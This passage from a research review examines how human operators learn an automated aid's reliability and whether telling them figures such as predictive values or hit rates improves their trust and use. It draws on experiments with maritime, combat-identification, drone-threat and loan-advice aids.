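For 83% of the maritime participants, one model fitted clearly better than the rest, but it was not the same model for everyone. Among these participants, the two delta rules together fitted best for 26% to 61% of each group, and the change-point model for up to 37%. The no-learning baseline fitted best for 47% of those whose aid dropped from 90% to 70%, 26% of those whose aid dropped to 50%, and 4% of those whose aid dropped to 30%. Many more people therefore seem to respond when the change is large. The three groups had the same task and instructions, so inattention alone does not explain a flat series of estimates.

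Flat estimates were even more common in a second set of experiments. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. After every trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and reported how accurate they expected it to be in future. Their beliefs moved in the correct direction at about half the rate of a Bayesian learner. Their beliefs also carried over between tasks, although the AI's accuracy differed across them. A belief ten points higher at the end of one task went with a starting belief three to four points higher in the next.

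The average rate of learning combines two very different responses. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the same 7,200 trials and found that 67% of reports were unchanged from the previous one. When participants did change their reports, they updated at close to the Bayesian rate. They were more likely to change a report the more a result conflicted with what they expected.

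Participants may learn something even when the belief they report doesn't change. Someone whose belief slips from 80% to 78% may not bother to move a slider, or may think in round numbers. Ten trials are also too few to identify a learning process with much confidence. When the researchers simulated people who never update their beliefs, the method picked the correct model only 60% of the time.

Some of the unchanged reports do seem to reflect a real failure to learn, however. Participants who never changed their report in 30 trials finished each task about 30 points away from the AI's actual score, as far off as they had started, even though they had seen results that conflicted with their beliefs as much as the others had. Everyone else narrowed the gap from about 31 points to 21. Even 21 points is a large error, because the researchers measured it against the AI's score on the trials participants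 had just watched, so a perfect tally would have produced no error.

The design of the slider may explain part of the difference between the two sets of experiments. In some earlier studies of probability learning, the slider started at the participant's last answer, so keeping that answer took less effort than changing it. Hutchinson and colleagues reset the slider to 50% each time, which removed that incentive but may have drawn answers towards 50%.

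### Trust that follows reliability, and trust that does not

Studies that measure trust after each result find a similar pattern of learning, though they also find other influences. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, tested 75 people's memory for pictures. In each of 40 trials, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received an aid's recommendation, chose again and learned whether their final answer was right. They knew the aid was imperfect but not whether it was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. An error by the aid lowered trust by about four or five points on a scale from 0 to 100, and a correct recommendation raised it by one or two.

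This asymmetry alone does not show that people judge errors unfairly, although researchers commonly describe it as a bias towards negative experiences. Under the delta rule, an error moves an estimate of 80% four times as far as a correct output does, because the error is four times as far from what the learner expected. The ratio in this experiment was about three to one, though that ratio is for trust, which is not the same as an estimate of reliability.

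Participants' own answers affected how they reacted to the aid, which is better evidence of bias. Among people who had first chosen the correct picture, bad advice lowered trust by 5.0 points if they followed it and 3.7 if they ignored it. Good advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a mistake and 1.2 when it confirmed a correct answer. These differences would not appear if trust depended only on how often the aid was right. An operator who rarely needs the aid may therefore come to trust it less than its record deserves.

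By the end, average trust was 57 with the 70% aid, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid. Forty trials were enough for average trust to reflect reliability, although people varied widely, especially with the 70% aid. Longer experience may make trust harder to shift. Yu, Conway and colleagues found that trust changed more slowly as users grew familiar with a system. The Bayesian model would predict this slowing, but a delta rule with a constant learning rate would not.

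When an aid's reliability changes gradually, operators' trust often doesn't change to match. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues used the blue-and-orange task in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, with 300 trials and no feedback. Trust fell as the aid declined from 100% to 50% reliability, but it also fell in the group whose aid improved from 50% to 100%. In a second experiment, the aid started at 70% reliability, and trust rose as the aid improved.

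Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to recover after an unreliable start, and that designers should not introduce an aid until it is reasonably reliable. The lack of feedback makes this conclusion difficult to judge. During the first 50 trials, participants whose aid was right 70% of the time trusted it less than others trusted an aid that was right 50% of the time, which suggests that they could barely tell how good either was. Over the last 150 trials, when the first group's aid was perfect, their accuracy stayed between 80% and 85%, although following every recommendation would have given them 100%.

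The later versions of this experiment, described earlier, found no reliable change in trust in either direction. In Holland and colleagues' version, which gave no feedback, participants' final accuracy still rose and fell with the aid's reliability, as it would if they deferred to the aid on many trials regardless of its quality. When Holland and Neyedli gave complete feedback on 300 trials, first impressions still seem to have outweighed it. The group that began with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout than the group that began with one that performed at chance, even though by the end the first group's aid performed at chance and the second group's was perfect.

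This is hard to reconcile with the maritime experiments, where feedback moved estimates towards the true level. One possible reason is that Hutchinson and colleagues asked for the probability that the next output would be correct, while Holland and Neyedli asked how strongly participants agreed that they could trust the system. The maritime participants also gave an estimate after every output rather than every ten trials, which may have made them pay more attention to the aid's record. If so, the maritime results overstate how much operators learn when nobody asks them for estimates.

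### Did the participants who heard a figure start out better informed?

The maritime data allow a rough comparison between participants who heard a figure in advance and those who did not. The two-kernel model includes an estimate of what each person believed before seeing any results. These are the group averages:

| Group | Figure given in advance | Aid's reliability over first 40 outputs | Fitted starting estimate |
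|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, low start | None | 60% | 58% |
| Experiment 1, high start | None | 90% | 78% |
| Experiment 2, low start | None | 55% | 67% |
| Experiment 2, constant | None | 75% | 69% |
| Experiment 2, high start | None | 95% | 74% |
| Experiment 3, drop to 30% | 90% | 90% | 84% |
| Experiment 3, drop to 50% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Experiment 3, drop to 70% | 90% | 90% | 77% |

The groups who heard the figure average 80%, compared with 69% for the others. This is only suggestive evidence that hearing the figure caused the 11-point difference, because the participants took part in different experiments and were not randomly assigned to hear it or not.

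The fitted starting values evidently also include some of what operators learned from the first few outputs. The two groups in the first experiment had identical information before the task began, yet their starting estimates differ by 20 points, and the model somewhat exaggerates the difference between them on the first vessel. It is therefore fairer to compare the informed groups with the one uninformed group whose aid also began at 90% reliability. That group's starting estimate was 78%, only two points below the informed average and well within the margin of error. The three informed groups differ from each other by as much as seven points, even though they had the same instructions and the same reliability for the first 40 vessels.

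None of the informed groups starts at the 90% they had been told. They may have discounted the figure, or the slider's starting position may have pulled their answers towards 50%.

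## Do operators who are told the figure use the aid better than those who are not?

Only a few experiments compare operators who know an aid's reliability with operators who don't, and their results conflict. In the one most favourable to giving the figure, people who knew how often a combat aid's warnings were right adjusted to its reliability better than people who did not. In a later one, with more than three times as many participants, students ended up following a threat detector's alerts about equally often whether or not they had its reliability figures. Some of this conflict is to be expected, because the benefit of a figure depends on how wrong the operator would have been without it.

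### How much could a figure help?

Operators who are not told how reliable an aid is still assume something, and a figure helps by correcting that assumption. In the maritime experiments, the uninformed groups' fitted starting estimates averaged 69%. If an aid is 90% reliable, an operator who starts at 69% is 21 points too low. Under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.03, feedback after every output narrows that gap to about 10 points after 25 outputs, 5 after 50 and 1 after 100. If an operator is told the correct figure and believes it, there is no gap to close. But averaged over the 100 outputs, that operator's estimate is only about 7 points closer to the truth than the uninformed operator's.

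If the aid is 70% reliable, an operator who happens to assume 69% starts out nearly right, so telling them the figure barely changes their estimate.

A more accurate belief helps only if it also changes what the operator does. If a miss is four times as bad as a needless response, as assumed earlier, an operator who cannot check alerts should respond to all of them as long as more than 20% are true. An operator who thinks half of the alerts are true will therefore act the same way as one who knows that 90% are. Being told the figure helps when the operator's mistaken belief and the true figure fall on opposite sides of a threshold, and it helps more the further the true figure is from that threshold.

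So telling operators the figure should help most when the aid is much better or worse than people assume, when operators are new to it, and when they get little feedback. The benefit should be smallest in a long experiment with a mediocre aid and feedback on every trial.

### An aid that answers "unknown"

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested a combat identification system, which soldiers use to avoid shooting their own side. Its output is particularly hard to interpret without a reliability figure. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* describes the kind that many NATO countries use, in which a device on the rifle sends a query and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it.

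In the simulated version, an answer always meant a friend. When no answer came, the aid reported "unknown", and the target could be an enemy, a neutral person or a friend whose transponder had failed. How often an "unknown" target is an enemy depends on facts that the soldier cannot see. If half of all targets are enemies and the rest are friends, 67% of "unknown" targets are enemies when half of the friends fail to answer, and 80% are when a quarter fail to answer. If one target in ten is an enemy and half of the friends fail to answer, the share falls to 18%.

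The 24 participants had to tell friends from enemies. The experiment compared having no aid with having one that was 67% or 80% reliable, and half of the participants were told these percentages. Schuler identifies the disclosed figure as the positive predictive value. Here that is the chance that an "unknown" target is an enemy, which a soldier needs to know when deciding.

Participants' use of the aid was hard to measure because an "unknown" reply does not recommend an action. A participant who shoots at an "unknown" target may be relying on the aid or may simply have recognised an enemy uniform. Wang and colleagues therefore used response bias (also called the response criterion), which here is the participant's readiness to call a target an enemy. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, an "unknown" reply should move the participant towards "enemy" by 0.7 in log odds with the 67%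 aid and by 1.4 with the 80% aid. Someone who uses the aid well should therefore shift twice as far with the 80% aid, however clearly they see the targets.

The informed participants' response bias tracked the aid's reliability more closely than the uninformed participants' did. This measure is better than most because it compares what people did with what they should have done. But each group had only 12 people. Groups that small give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Experiments of this size that find a significant effect tend to overstate it.

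It is also unclear how the figure worked. If it improved use by making beliefs more accurate, participants who thought the aid more reliable should have leaned further towards "enemy", but participants' beliefs did not correlate with their use of the aid. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because with 24 people a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, and people who have all heard the same figure should differ little in what they believe. The figure may instead have drawn attention to the "unknown" replies, or participants may have taken it as a hint about how the experimenters expected them to behave.

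### Error counts, several drones and a biased detector

Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) had participants look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of military terrain, with help from either a human or an automated aid. Half of them learned how many errors the aid had made, but only after finishing the 200-trial task. According to Schuler, people who had this information showed a preference for both kinds of aid.

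Participants saw the count only after those 200 trials, so it could change their opinion of the aid but not their performance on the trials. Plausibly, experience had left them with a worse opinion of the aid than its record justified, which would fit the slow learning and the strong reactions to single errors described in the previous section. The result is weaker evidence on whether the figure led to better use, because a stronger preference for an aid is an improvement only if the aid does better than the person. If the aid is poor, a count of its errors ought to make people like it less.

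Knowing that one aid is poor can affect how an operator treats the others. Walliser and colleagues (2016) used a task with four drones. Schuler lists their experiment, along with those by Dzindolet and colleagues and by Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), as one in which people who knew the automation's overall success rate used it more appropriately. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) give a less favourable account in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reporting that a single inaccurate system led participants to trust similar but independent systems less and check them more often. Checking drones that work well takes time that the operator could spend on the one that doesn't. Giving a separate figure for each drone should prevent this, but only if the operator judges each drone by its own figure.

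Knowing which way an aid tends to err also changes behaviour. Justin Hollands, a researcher at Canada's defence research agency, told Motherboard that in experiments with a biased automatic target detector, participants who knew about the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. Hollands gave no numbers, and this change was not obviously an improvement. An alert from a detector that alerts too readily is weaker evidence than one from a stricter detector of the same quality, so a user who knows about such a bias should give the alerts less weight, not report more targets too. Hollands added that participants detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whichever way it was biased.

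The precision of the information may also matter. In one experiment, participants supervised an imperfect automated task in the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simulation in which people do several flight tasks at once, and performed better when they had specific percentages for the automation's reliability. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) used the same battery and found that participants who knew the automation's hit rate performed no better than uninformed participants, although the uninformed group came from an earlier study.

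### A threat detector with and without its figures

Schuler ran the most detailed comparison, using the drone task described at the start, in which students steer and look for threats at the same time. The detector was right on 70 of 100 trials. It gave 60 alerts, 40 of them true, and gave no alert on the other 40 trials, 30 of which had no threat. Its positive predictive value was therefore 67% and its negative predictive value 75%.

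The analysis covers 78 students in three groups of 26. One group received the two predictive values as percentages, another received the same information as frequencies (counts of cases), and the third received no information in advance. All the students got feedback on their performance after each trial and earned a bonus that depended on their score. The table shows how often they acted on the detector's output without looking at the photographs.

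| | Trials 1–25 | Trials 26–50 | Trials 51–75 | Trials 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alerts followed unchecked** | | | | |
| No figures | 33% | 43% | 48% | 55% |
| Percentages | 30% | 40% | 57% | 57% |
| Frequencies | 27% | 46% | 56% | 55% |
| **Silences accepted unchecked** | | | | |
| No figures | 28% | 32% | 35% | 42% |
| Percentages | 29% | 39% | 50% | 51% |
| Frequencies | 48% | 52% | 57% | 54% |

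All three groups checked less as they gained experience, and they did not differ statistically significantly in compliance or reliance. Schuler concludes that the figures did not affect how often students complied with alerts, but that students who had them adjusted slightly faster and settled down sooner. By the third quarter, the two informed groups had nearly stopped changing, while the uninformed group was still checking less with each quarter. Schuler suggests that the figures spared students from estimating the detector's accuracy, so they could choose a strategy sooner, but says that this needs further research.

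The evidence that informed operators adjust faster is weak. Showing this requires testing whether the groups' trends differ over time, and Schuler reports no such difference. In the third quarter, the informed students followed about 8 percentage points more alerts than the uninformed ones, with a standard error of nearly 10 points. If a figure gave people a head start, the difference should also have been largest in the first quarter, but the informed groups followed slightly fewer alerts than the uninformed group in that quarter. They may have wanted to check the figures for themselves.

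In the first quarter, students given the predictive value as frequencies accepted 48% of silences, compared with 28% for uninformed students. But students given it as percentages accepted only 29%, so knowing the predictive value was not enough to produce the difference.

These results also do not show that the figures had no effect, because students varied so much. In the last quarter, 7 of the 26 uninformed students followed nearly every alert without checking, while another 7 checked nearly every one. As a result, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in compliance between informed and uninformed students in that quarter extends about 20 points in either direction. An experiment would need about 260 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference.

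Schuler reports a significant difference in the number of students who accepted nearly every silence without checking. In the last quarter, 10 students given frequencies did so, compared with 5 given percentages and 4 given no figures. The test gives a p-value below 0.001, but its result matches a calculation that counts each student four times, once per quarter, as if 312 different people had taken part. In the last quarter alone, a difference this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

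Telling students the figures led them to ignore more alerts without looking at the photographs. Informed students did this with 3% to 7% of alerts, depending on the group and quarter, compared with 1% or 2% among the uninformed. Two alerts in three were true, and reporting a threat took no more time than not reporting one, so students who didn't look would have done better to follow the alert. Knowing that a third of the alerts were false may have tempted them to guess which ones.

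The figures barely affected scores. Out of a possible 1,500 points, the uninformed students averaged 1,036, those given percentages 1,039 and those given frequencies 1,060. Practice made a much bigger difference. From the first quarter to the last, the three groups improved by 42 to 49 points out of 375. They did so by steering better, but their accuracy in detecting threats after an alert fell from 80–84% to 74–77%.

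This is a weak test of whether figures help, because the students were not randomly assigned to receive them. The uninformed group came from an earlier experiment in the same dissertation. Differences between the groups in when they took part, or in who volunteered, could have hidden a real effect or created a false one.

Second, the detector's reliability was close to what people tend to assume anyway. Schuler deliberately chose a level near 70% because operators in other experiments switch between checking and following at around that point. As Schuler acknowledges, participants can then remain unsure what to do even when they know the figures. They also lose little by choosing wrongly. In the earlier example of when to check, a correct decision gained as much as an error lost, and each check deducted half that amount, which is a quarter of the difference between being right and being wrong.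 Accepting a silence that is right 75% of the time therefore yields the same on average as checking it. Schuler thought that a very good or very poor detector would be less interesting because participants would probably just follow or ignore it. But a figure given at the start should be most useful for those detectors, since an uninformed operator has to discover how good or bad they are.

### A navigation aid stated to be 75% or 95% reliable

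Kennedy, Bliss and Nunes, in *Impact of Device Reliability and Route Exposure on Navigational Performance*, told every participant a reliability figure and varied how high it was. In a driving simulator, 41 students played ambulance drivers who had to collect three patients and return to the hospital by the shortest route. They spent 12 minutes studying that route on maps and in pictures or videos of its turns, then drove it twice with a navigation aid that gave spoken directions. Before one drive they were told that the aid was 75% reliable, and before the other that it was 95% reliable. The order varied between participants.

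The stated figure had no significant effect on any of the seven measures, which included speed, distance, time and whether the driver completed the task. Drives took an average of 510 seconds when the aid was described as 75% reliable and 483 seconds when it was described as 95% reliable. Thirteen of the 41 drivers ran out of time with the 75% description and eight with the 95% description. Experience had a clearer effect. Average time fell from 551 seconds on the first drive to 442 on the second, and the number who ran out of time fell from 15 to 6.

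Kennedy and colleagues conclude that drivers relied more on their experience of the aid than on what the experimenters had told them. They distinguish reputed credibility, which comes from what others report, from experienced credibility, which comes from first-hand use. The aid's fourth direction departed from the route drivers had studied, although following it would still have got them to their destination. According to the researchers, drivers noticed the mismatch but hesitated to override the aid on the first drive, then quickly gave up on it during the second, even if they had just been told it was 95% reliable.

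That may be what happened, but the measures cannot show it because none of them records how often drivers followed the directions. A driver who ignored the aid and remembered the route could do as well as one who followed good advice. Drivers would also have been faster the second time simply because they had driven the route before.

The result is also weaker evidence of no effect than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in driving time runs from 61 seconds slower with the higher figure to 114 seconds faster, so the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as that of practice, which was 109 seconds. Each average combines first and second drives. The first drive alone would be a better test, because drivers then had only the stated figure to judge the aid by, but Kennedy and colleagues do not report that comparison.

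Another problem is that the directions the drivers heard were, by the researchers' own account, "only occasionally correct" for the rest of the first drive, which is hard to reconcile with either 75% or 95%. It is sensible for a driver to disregard a figure that looks false, so the experiment offers little guidance on the effect of telling operators an accurate one.

### Trust, use and performance

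These experiments also measured different things, and information about an aid can affect one without affecting the others. Wang and colleagues measured use, and Dzindolet and colleagues measured something closer to preference. Kennedy and colleagues measured only performance, which depends on driving skill and memory for the route as well as on the aid. Schuler measured both use and performance, which can be only weakly linked. The students who had frequencies accepted many more silences than the uninformed students in the first quarter, but scored only about 7 points more out of 375.

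A change in trust is even harder to interpret. Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 publications on attempts to match people's trust to what an automated system can do, and found mixed results. They also criticise how most researchers judge success. The most common method is to check whether people trust a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. This tests resolution but not calibration, because people can pass while trusting both systems too little. Only 18 of the publications compared people's behaviour with ideal behaviour.

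In one experiment in the review, Khastgir and colleagues told people what an automated vehicle could and couldn't do. This increased trust in both a more capable and a less capable vehicle. Accidents with the less capable vehicle fell even though people trusted it more. Knowing the vehicle's limits may have let people trust it within those limits and take more care beyond them. A single percentage doesn't describe those limits, so the result only indirectly supports telling operators a reliability figure.

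Knowing about a fault also helps little if the operator cannot correct for it. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, found that a ten-second delay in a combat identification aid harmed performance whether or not users knew about it. A soldier who knows the information is ten seconds old still lacks the current information. A reliability figure is more useful than knowing about such a delay when the operator can check the evidence or weigh it against the aid's output.

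Average results may also hide a benefit to some people. Kraus and colleagues, also in the review, told people about a system's reliability and reputation before they used it. Those with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking hard, relied more on the reliability information when deciding how far to trust the system. If only some people use a figure, an experiment with 12 or 26 people per group could easily miss the benefit.

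Operators who are not told the figure soon learn something about the aid's reliability by using it. Wischnewski and colleagues report that people without special support can generally tell reliable systems from unreliable ones, although they often trust poor systems too much and good ones too little.

Workplaces often provide much less feedback than these experiments did. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies in their review, and few studies with experts. In Schuler's experiment, each student saw 60 alerts in 100 trials and learned after each trial whether their response had been right. The airport scanner described earlier would produce about six alerts per 100 bags, so screeners learning its 16% predictive value from experience would need about 1,000 bags to see as many alerts as Schuler's students did. A stated figure should help the screeners more than it helped the students,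 provided that someone measured it under conditions similar to those the screeners work in.

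## Which figure should operators be given, and in what form?

An airport could truthfully tell its screeners that the scanner described earlier is 95% accurate, or that 16% of its alarms are true. A screener who has heard only the first figure will probably take an alarm much more seriously than one who has heard only the second. Most experiments in the previous section compared one kind of figure with none, so they cannot show which kind works best. Du and colleagues compared three kinds, and other researchers have compared ways of presenting the same figure.

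### How a true figure misleads

The scanner has a hit rate and a correct rejection rate of 95% each, and 1% of bags contain a threat. The easiest way to see why so few of its alarms are true is to count what happens to 10,000 bags:

- 100 bags contain a threat. The scanner sounds an alarm for 95 of them and misses 5.
- 9,900 bags contain no threat. The scanner sounds an alarm for 495 of them and stays silent for 9,405.

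If an aid screens 10,000 bags, 100 of them dangerous, and detects 95% of the dangerous bags with a 5% false alarm rate, it raises 590 alarms, of which 95 (16%) are true. There are about five false alarms for every true one because harmless bags outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1. When the aid stays silent, it is wrong about only 5 of 9,410 bags. Its overall success rate is also 95%, but an operator can't judge from either that figure or the detection rate how likely an alarm is to be true.

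Du and colleagues give three reasons why people struggle to work out the chance that an alarm is true from the hit rate. They may not know the base rate, they may know it but ignore it, or they may confuse the chance of an alarm given a threat with the chance of a threat given an alarm. The same problem arises in medicine. Doctors often hear that a new test is, say, 99% accurate for both infected and healthy patients, but if one patient in 1,000 has the infection, only about 9% of positive results are true.

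Hit and correct rejection rates have the advantage that a manufacturer can measure them once and quote them to every customer. Predictive values change with the base rate, so someone has to calculate them for each workplace, and the question is whether operators can do this themselves.

### Three kinds of figure for the same detector

Du and colleagues divided 60 students into three groups of 20 for the drone task, in which students steer while looking for threats in photographs. One group received the detector's two predictive values, another its overall success rate, and the third its hit and correct rejection rates. No group was told the base rate. Each student did 50 trials with the weaker detector (74% overall) and 50 with the stronger one (90% overall), and the order varied between students.

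| | Predictive values | Overall success rate | Hit and correct rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weaker detector** | | | |
| Figures given | 54% and 92% | 74% | 87% and 69% |
| Silences accepted unchecked | 84% | 47% | 38% |
| Alerts followed unchecked | 18% | 32% | 33% |
| Total score per trial (out of 15) | 10.97 | 10.58 | 9.93 |
| **Stronger detector** | | | |
| Figures given | 78% and 97% | 90% | 93% and 89% |
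| Silences accepted unchecked | 91% | 80% | 60% |
| Alerts followed unchecked | 48% | 58% | 55% |
| Total score per trial (out of 15) | 12.22 | 12.15 | 11.38 |

The kind of figure greatly affected reliance. Students who knew the predictive values accepted significantly more silences than either of the other groups, especially with the weaker detector. They also scored significantly more than students who had the hit and correct rejection rates, by an average of 0.94 points per trial across the two detectors. This was about two-thirds of what students gained from a detector with twice the sensitivity.

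However, the predictive values did not lead to significantly higher scores than the overall success rate. The kind of figure had no significant effect on trust, compliance or detection. With the weaker detector, for example, the three groups detected threats with 84% to 86% accuracy. The differences in total score came from steering, because students who looked at the photographs less often had more time to steer. Based on the checking rates in Schuler's later reanalysis, students with the weaker detector looked at the photographs on about 22 of 50 trials when given the predictive values, 29 when given the overall success rate, and 31 when given the hit and correct rejection rates.

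Students may have taken whichever percentage seemed to apply to a silence as the chance that the silence was right. The reliance results fit this explanation well, because students accepted a larger share of silences at each higher percentage: 38% when the figure was 69%, 47% at 74%, 60% at 89%, 80% at 90%, 84% at 92% and 91% at 97%. If so, the correct rejection rate of 69% did harm because it made the weaker detector's silences, which were right 92% of the time, look unreliable.

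If that is what happened, the same confusion would have a different effect at an airport, where threats are rare. A screener who mistook the correct rejection rate for the chance that a silence was right would put that chance at 95% when it is 99.95%, which hardly matters. A screener who mistook the hit rate for the chance that an alarm was true would put that chance at 95% when it is 16%. The confusion makes people check too many silences when threats are common and believe too many alarms when they are rare. Du and colleagues set the base rate at 30%, so their experiment did not test the second, more dangerous mistake.

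### Should reliance equal the predictive value?

Du and colleagues call the predictive values the "gold standard of optimal behaviors". If 92% of silences are correct, they argue, an operator needs to check only 8% of them. They therefore judge the group given predictive values, at 84%, to be close to ideal. They apply the same reasoning to airport screening and say that, leaving aside the consequences of a missed threat, the screener needs to check only 16 bags for every 100 alarms.

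This is poor advice because all the alarms sound the same, so the operator can't tell which 16 bags to check. A screener who opened 16 at random would expect to find only two or three of the 16 threats. In the drone task, a student who checked 8% of the 26 times the weaker detector stayed silent would check two, and would have an 85% chance of finding neither of the two missed threats. This is probability matching again, and the best policy is still to check every case or none.

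Checking a detector's silence or alert is worthwhile only if it gains more points than it loses. A correct detection decision earned students up to five points and a wrong one earned nothing. Schuler estimated the loss from 12,500 trials by other students in the same task, who scored 3.97 fewer points for steering on trials when they checked the photographs. Checking a silence from the weaker detector prevents an error 8% of the time, so it gains at most about 0.4 points. Checking an alert prevents an error 46% of the time, so it gains at most 2.3 points. Both gains are smaller than the loss, so a student who wanted the highest score should have accepted every silence and followed every alert from both detectors.

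The estimate of 3.97 points is rough, because the students who steered badly may also have checked most. But the conclusion holds as long as each check loses a student more than 2.3 points. In Du and colleagues' pilot study, students who only steered averaged 8.8 points out of 10. If they could have kept up that score while simply following the weaker detector, they would have earned about 12.5 points per trial, well above the 9.9 to 11.0 that the three groups averaged.

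Judged by this policy, the predictive values still produced the best reliance, because 84% is closer to 100% than 47% or 38% is. But the students who had them followed only 18% of alerts unchecked, which was further from the best policy than any other group. That difference could be chance. It might also have arisen because 54% was the only figure that made an alert sound little better than a coin toss. Some of the checking may have had nothing to do with misunderstanding, since some students said that steering was boring and that they preferred looking at the photographs.

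How often people follow advice is a poor measure of how well they use it, and this is true of machine-learning advisers too. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. Those people could be right anywhere from 33.3% to 100% of the time, depending on which advice they reject.

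### What individual students did

Group averages can also hide what individuals do. An average reliance of 38% could come from 20 students who each accepted about 38% of silences, or from a few who accepted nearly all of them and many who accepted almost none. Schuler reanalysed Du and colleagues' data by counting the students who used a single response at least 90% of the time, separately for the first and second 25 trials with each detector. These are the counts for the second 25 trials with the weaker detector:

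| Students out of 20 who | Predictive values | Overall success rate | Hit and correct rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted nearly every silence | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Checked nearly every silence | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Followed nearly every alert | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Checked nearly every alert | 11 | 9 | 9 |

Most students given the hit and correct rejection rates had settled on one response to silences, and 11 of them had settled on checking. Only six had done that in the first 25 trials, so this group's checking got worse with practice and feedback on every trial. The number who checked nearly every silence from the stronger detector also rose, from three to six.

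Of the 20 students who knew the predictive values, 14 accepted nearly every silence, compared with 7 of the other 40. This difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the 14 weren't necessarily following an all-or-nothing policy. There were about 13 silences in 25 trials, so a student could check one of them and still reach Schuler's 90% threshold. If all 20 students had matched the 92% figure by checking silences at random, about 15 would still have reached that threshold.

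The alerts allow a better test, because a student matching the 54% figure would follow only about half of them without checking. Hardly anyone can have done so consistently, since 11 of the 20 students checked nearly every alert, two followed nearly every one, and the group followed 17% without checking. The students seem to have used the figures to decide that they could safely accept silences but needed to check alerts. This was a sensible response to figures of 92% and 54%, even though the scoring made checking alerts a poor choice.

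Students may need time to act on a predictive value even when it is high. With the stronger detector, those who knew that 78% of alerts were true followed 36% of alerts without checking them in the first 25 trials and 59% in the next 25. The other two groups' compliance fell by about six percentage points.

Du and colleagues had no group without a figure, so their experiment can't show whether the predictive values helped, the hit and correct rejection rates hurt, or both. As a rough comparison, 25 students in another of Schuler's experiments did the drone task without any figures, using a detector whose silences were also right 92% of the time. Only one of them (4%) accepted nearly every silence in the first 25 trials, and eight (32%) did in the next 25. Among Du and colleagues' students, the shares were 55% and 70% with the predictive values, 10% in both halves with the overall success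 rate, and 25% in both halves with the hit and correct rejection rates.

This suggests that the predictive values helped, and that the other figures were not much better than giving no figure. The comparison is imperfect, because threats were rarer for the uninformed students and their detector gave more false alarms. Half of Du and colleagues' students had also done 50 earlier trials with the stronger detector. The uninformed students partly caught up, with 14 of the 25 accepting nearly every silence in the last quarter of their 100 trials.

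### Percentages or frequencies?

The count of 10,000 bags is an example of natural frequencies, meaning counts from a single sample that keeps threats and non-threats in their real proportions. Because the counts already reflect the base rate, an operator only has to divide the 95 true alarms by all 590 alarms to find the chance that an alarm is true. Restating percentages as whole numbers is not enough, because an operator who hears that the scanner flags 95 of every 100 threats and 5 of every 100 harmless bags must still find out how common threats are and allow for it.

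The best-known evidence for natural frequencies comes from doctors. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 doctors four diagnostic problems, each with a positive test result, and asked for the chance that the patient had the disease. According to Schuler, the doctors answered correctly in 10% of cases when the information came as probabilities and in 46%, still less than half, when it came as natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs's 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles also found that people reason better with natural frequencies.

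These experiments tested whether people can calculate a predictive value from other figures. Operators who are given the predictive value have nothing to calculate, so the experiments do not show that they would do better with "two out of three alerts are true" than with "67% of alerts are true". In Schuler's test of the two formats, described in the previous section, students given frequencies at first accepted more silences without checking than students given percentages, but the difference had almost disappeared by the last quarter.

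The early gap could still be real, since a difference that size in one quarter would arise by chance only about one time in 25. But with four quarters and several measures, a chance difference was more likely to appear somewhere. The case for frequencies is stronger in training, or wherever an operator has only the manufacturer's hit and correct rejection rates and must combine them with a local base rate. Du and colleagues suggest testing hit and correct rejection rates again with the base rate supplied, and comparing probabilities with natural frequencies.

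### Displays and analogies

An operator who hears a figure before starting work may not have it in mind when the aid gives an output. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) tested four ways of displaying predictive values in the combat identification task, in which an aid reports targets as friendly or "unknown". They used a pie chart or a random mesh, either integrated with the other information or separate from it. Du and colleagues report that participants used the aid more appropriately, and were better at telling friend from foe, when the display was integrated and when it was a mesh.

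The improvement in sensitivity is notable because a predictive value contains no information about whether a particular "unknown" target is a friend. An integrated display may have helped simply because participants did not have to look away from the target. If so, a separate display could worsen performance even when its figure is useful.

Showing the information on the same screen doesn't always help, though. Fletcher and colleagues (2017) asked participants to look for targets in simulated sonar returns, with rings on the display to indicate how likely a target was. The rings changed how readily participants reported a target and where they directed their attention, but did not improve their ability to distinguish targets from noise.

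Another possibility is that people see the figure but have little sense of what it means. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with loan applications. The 281 participants decided whether to approve each of ten loans, saw a machine-learning system's recommendation, and decided again. One group saw only the recommendation, and another also learned that the system was 75% accurate. A third group saw that figure with an analogy comparing the system to a five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains or the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against Covid.

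The analogies did not lead people to use the recommendations more appropriately, and participants' skill with numbers made no significant difference. A second experiment, in which 248 people each saw analogies from several subjects, had the same result. He and colleagues conclude that poor understanding of the percentage is not what stops people from following good advice. They suspect the reason is that people overestimate their own ability.

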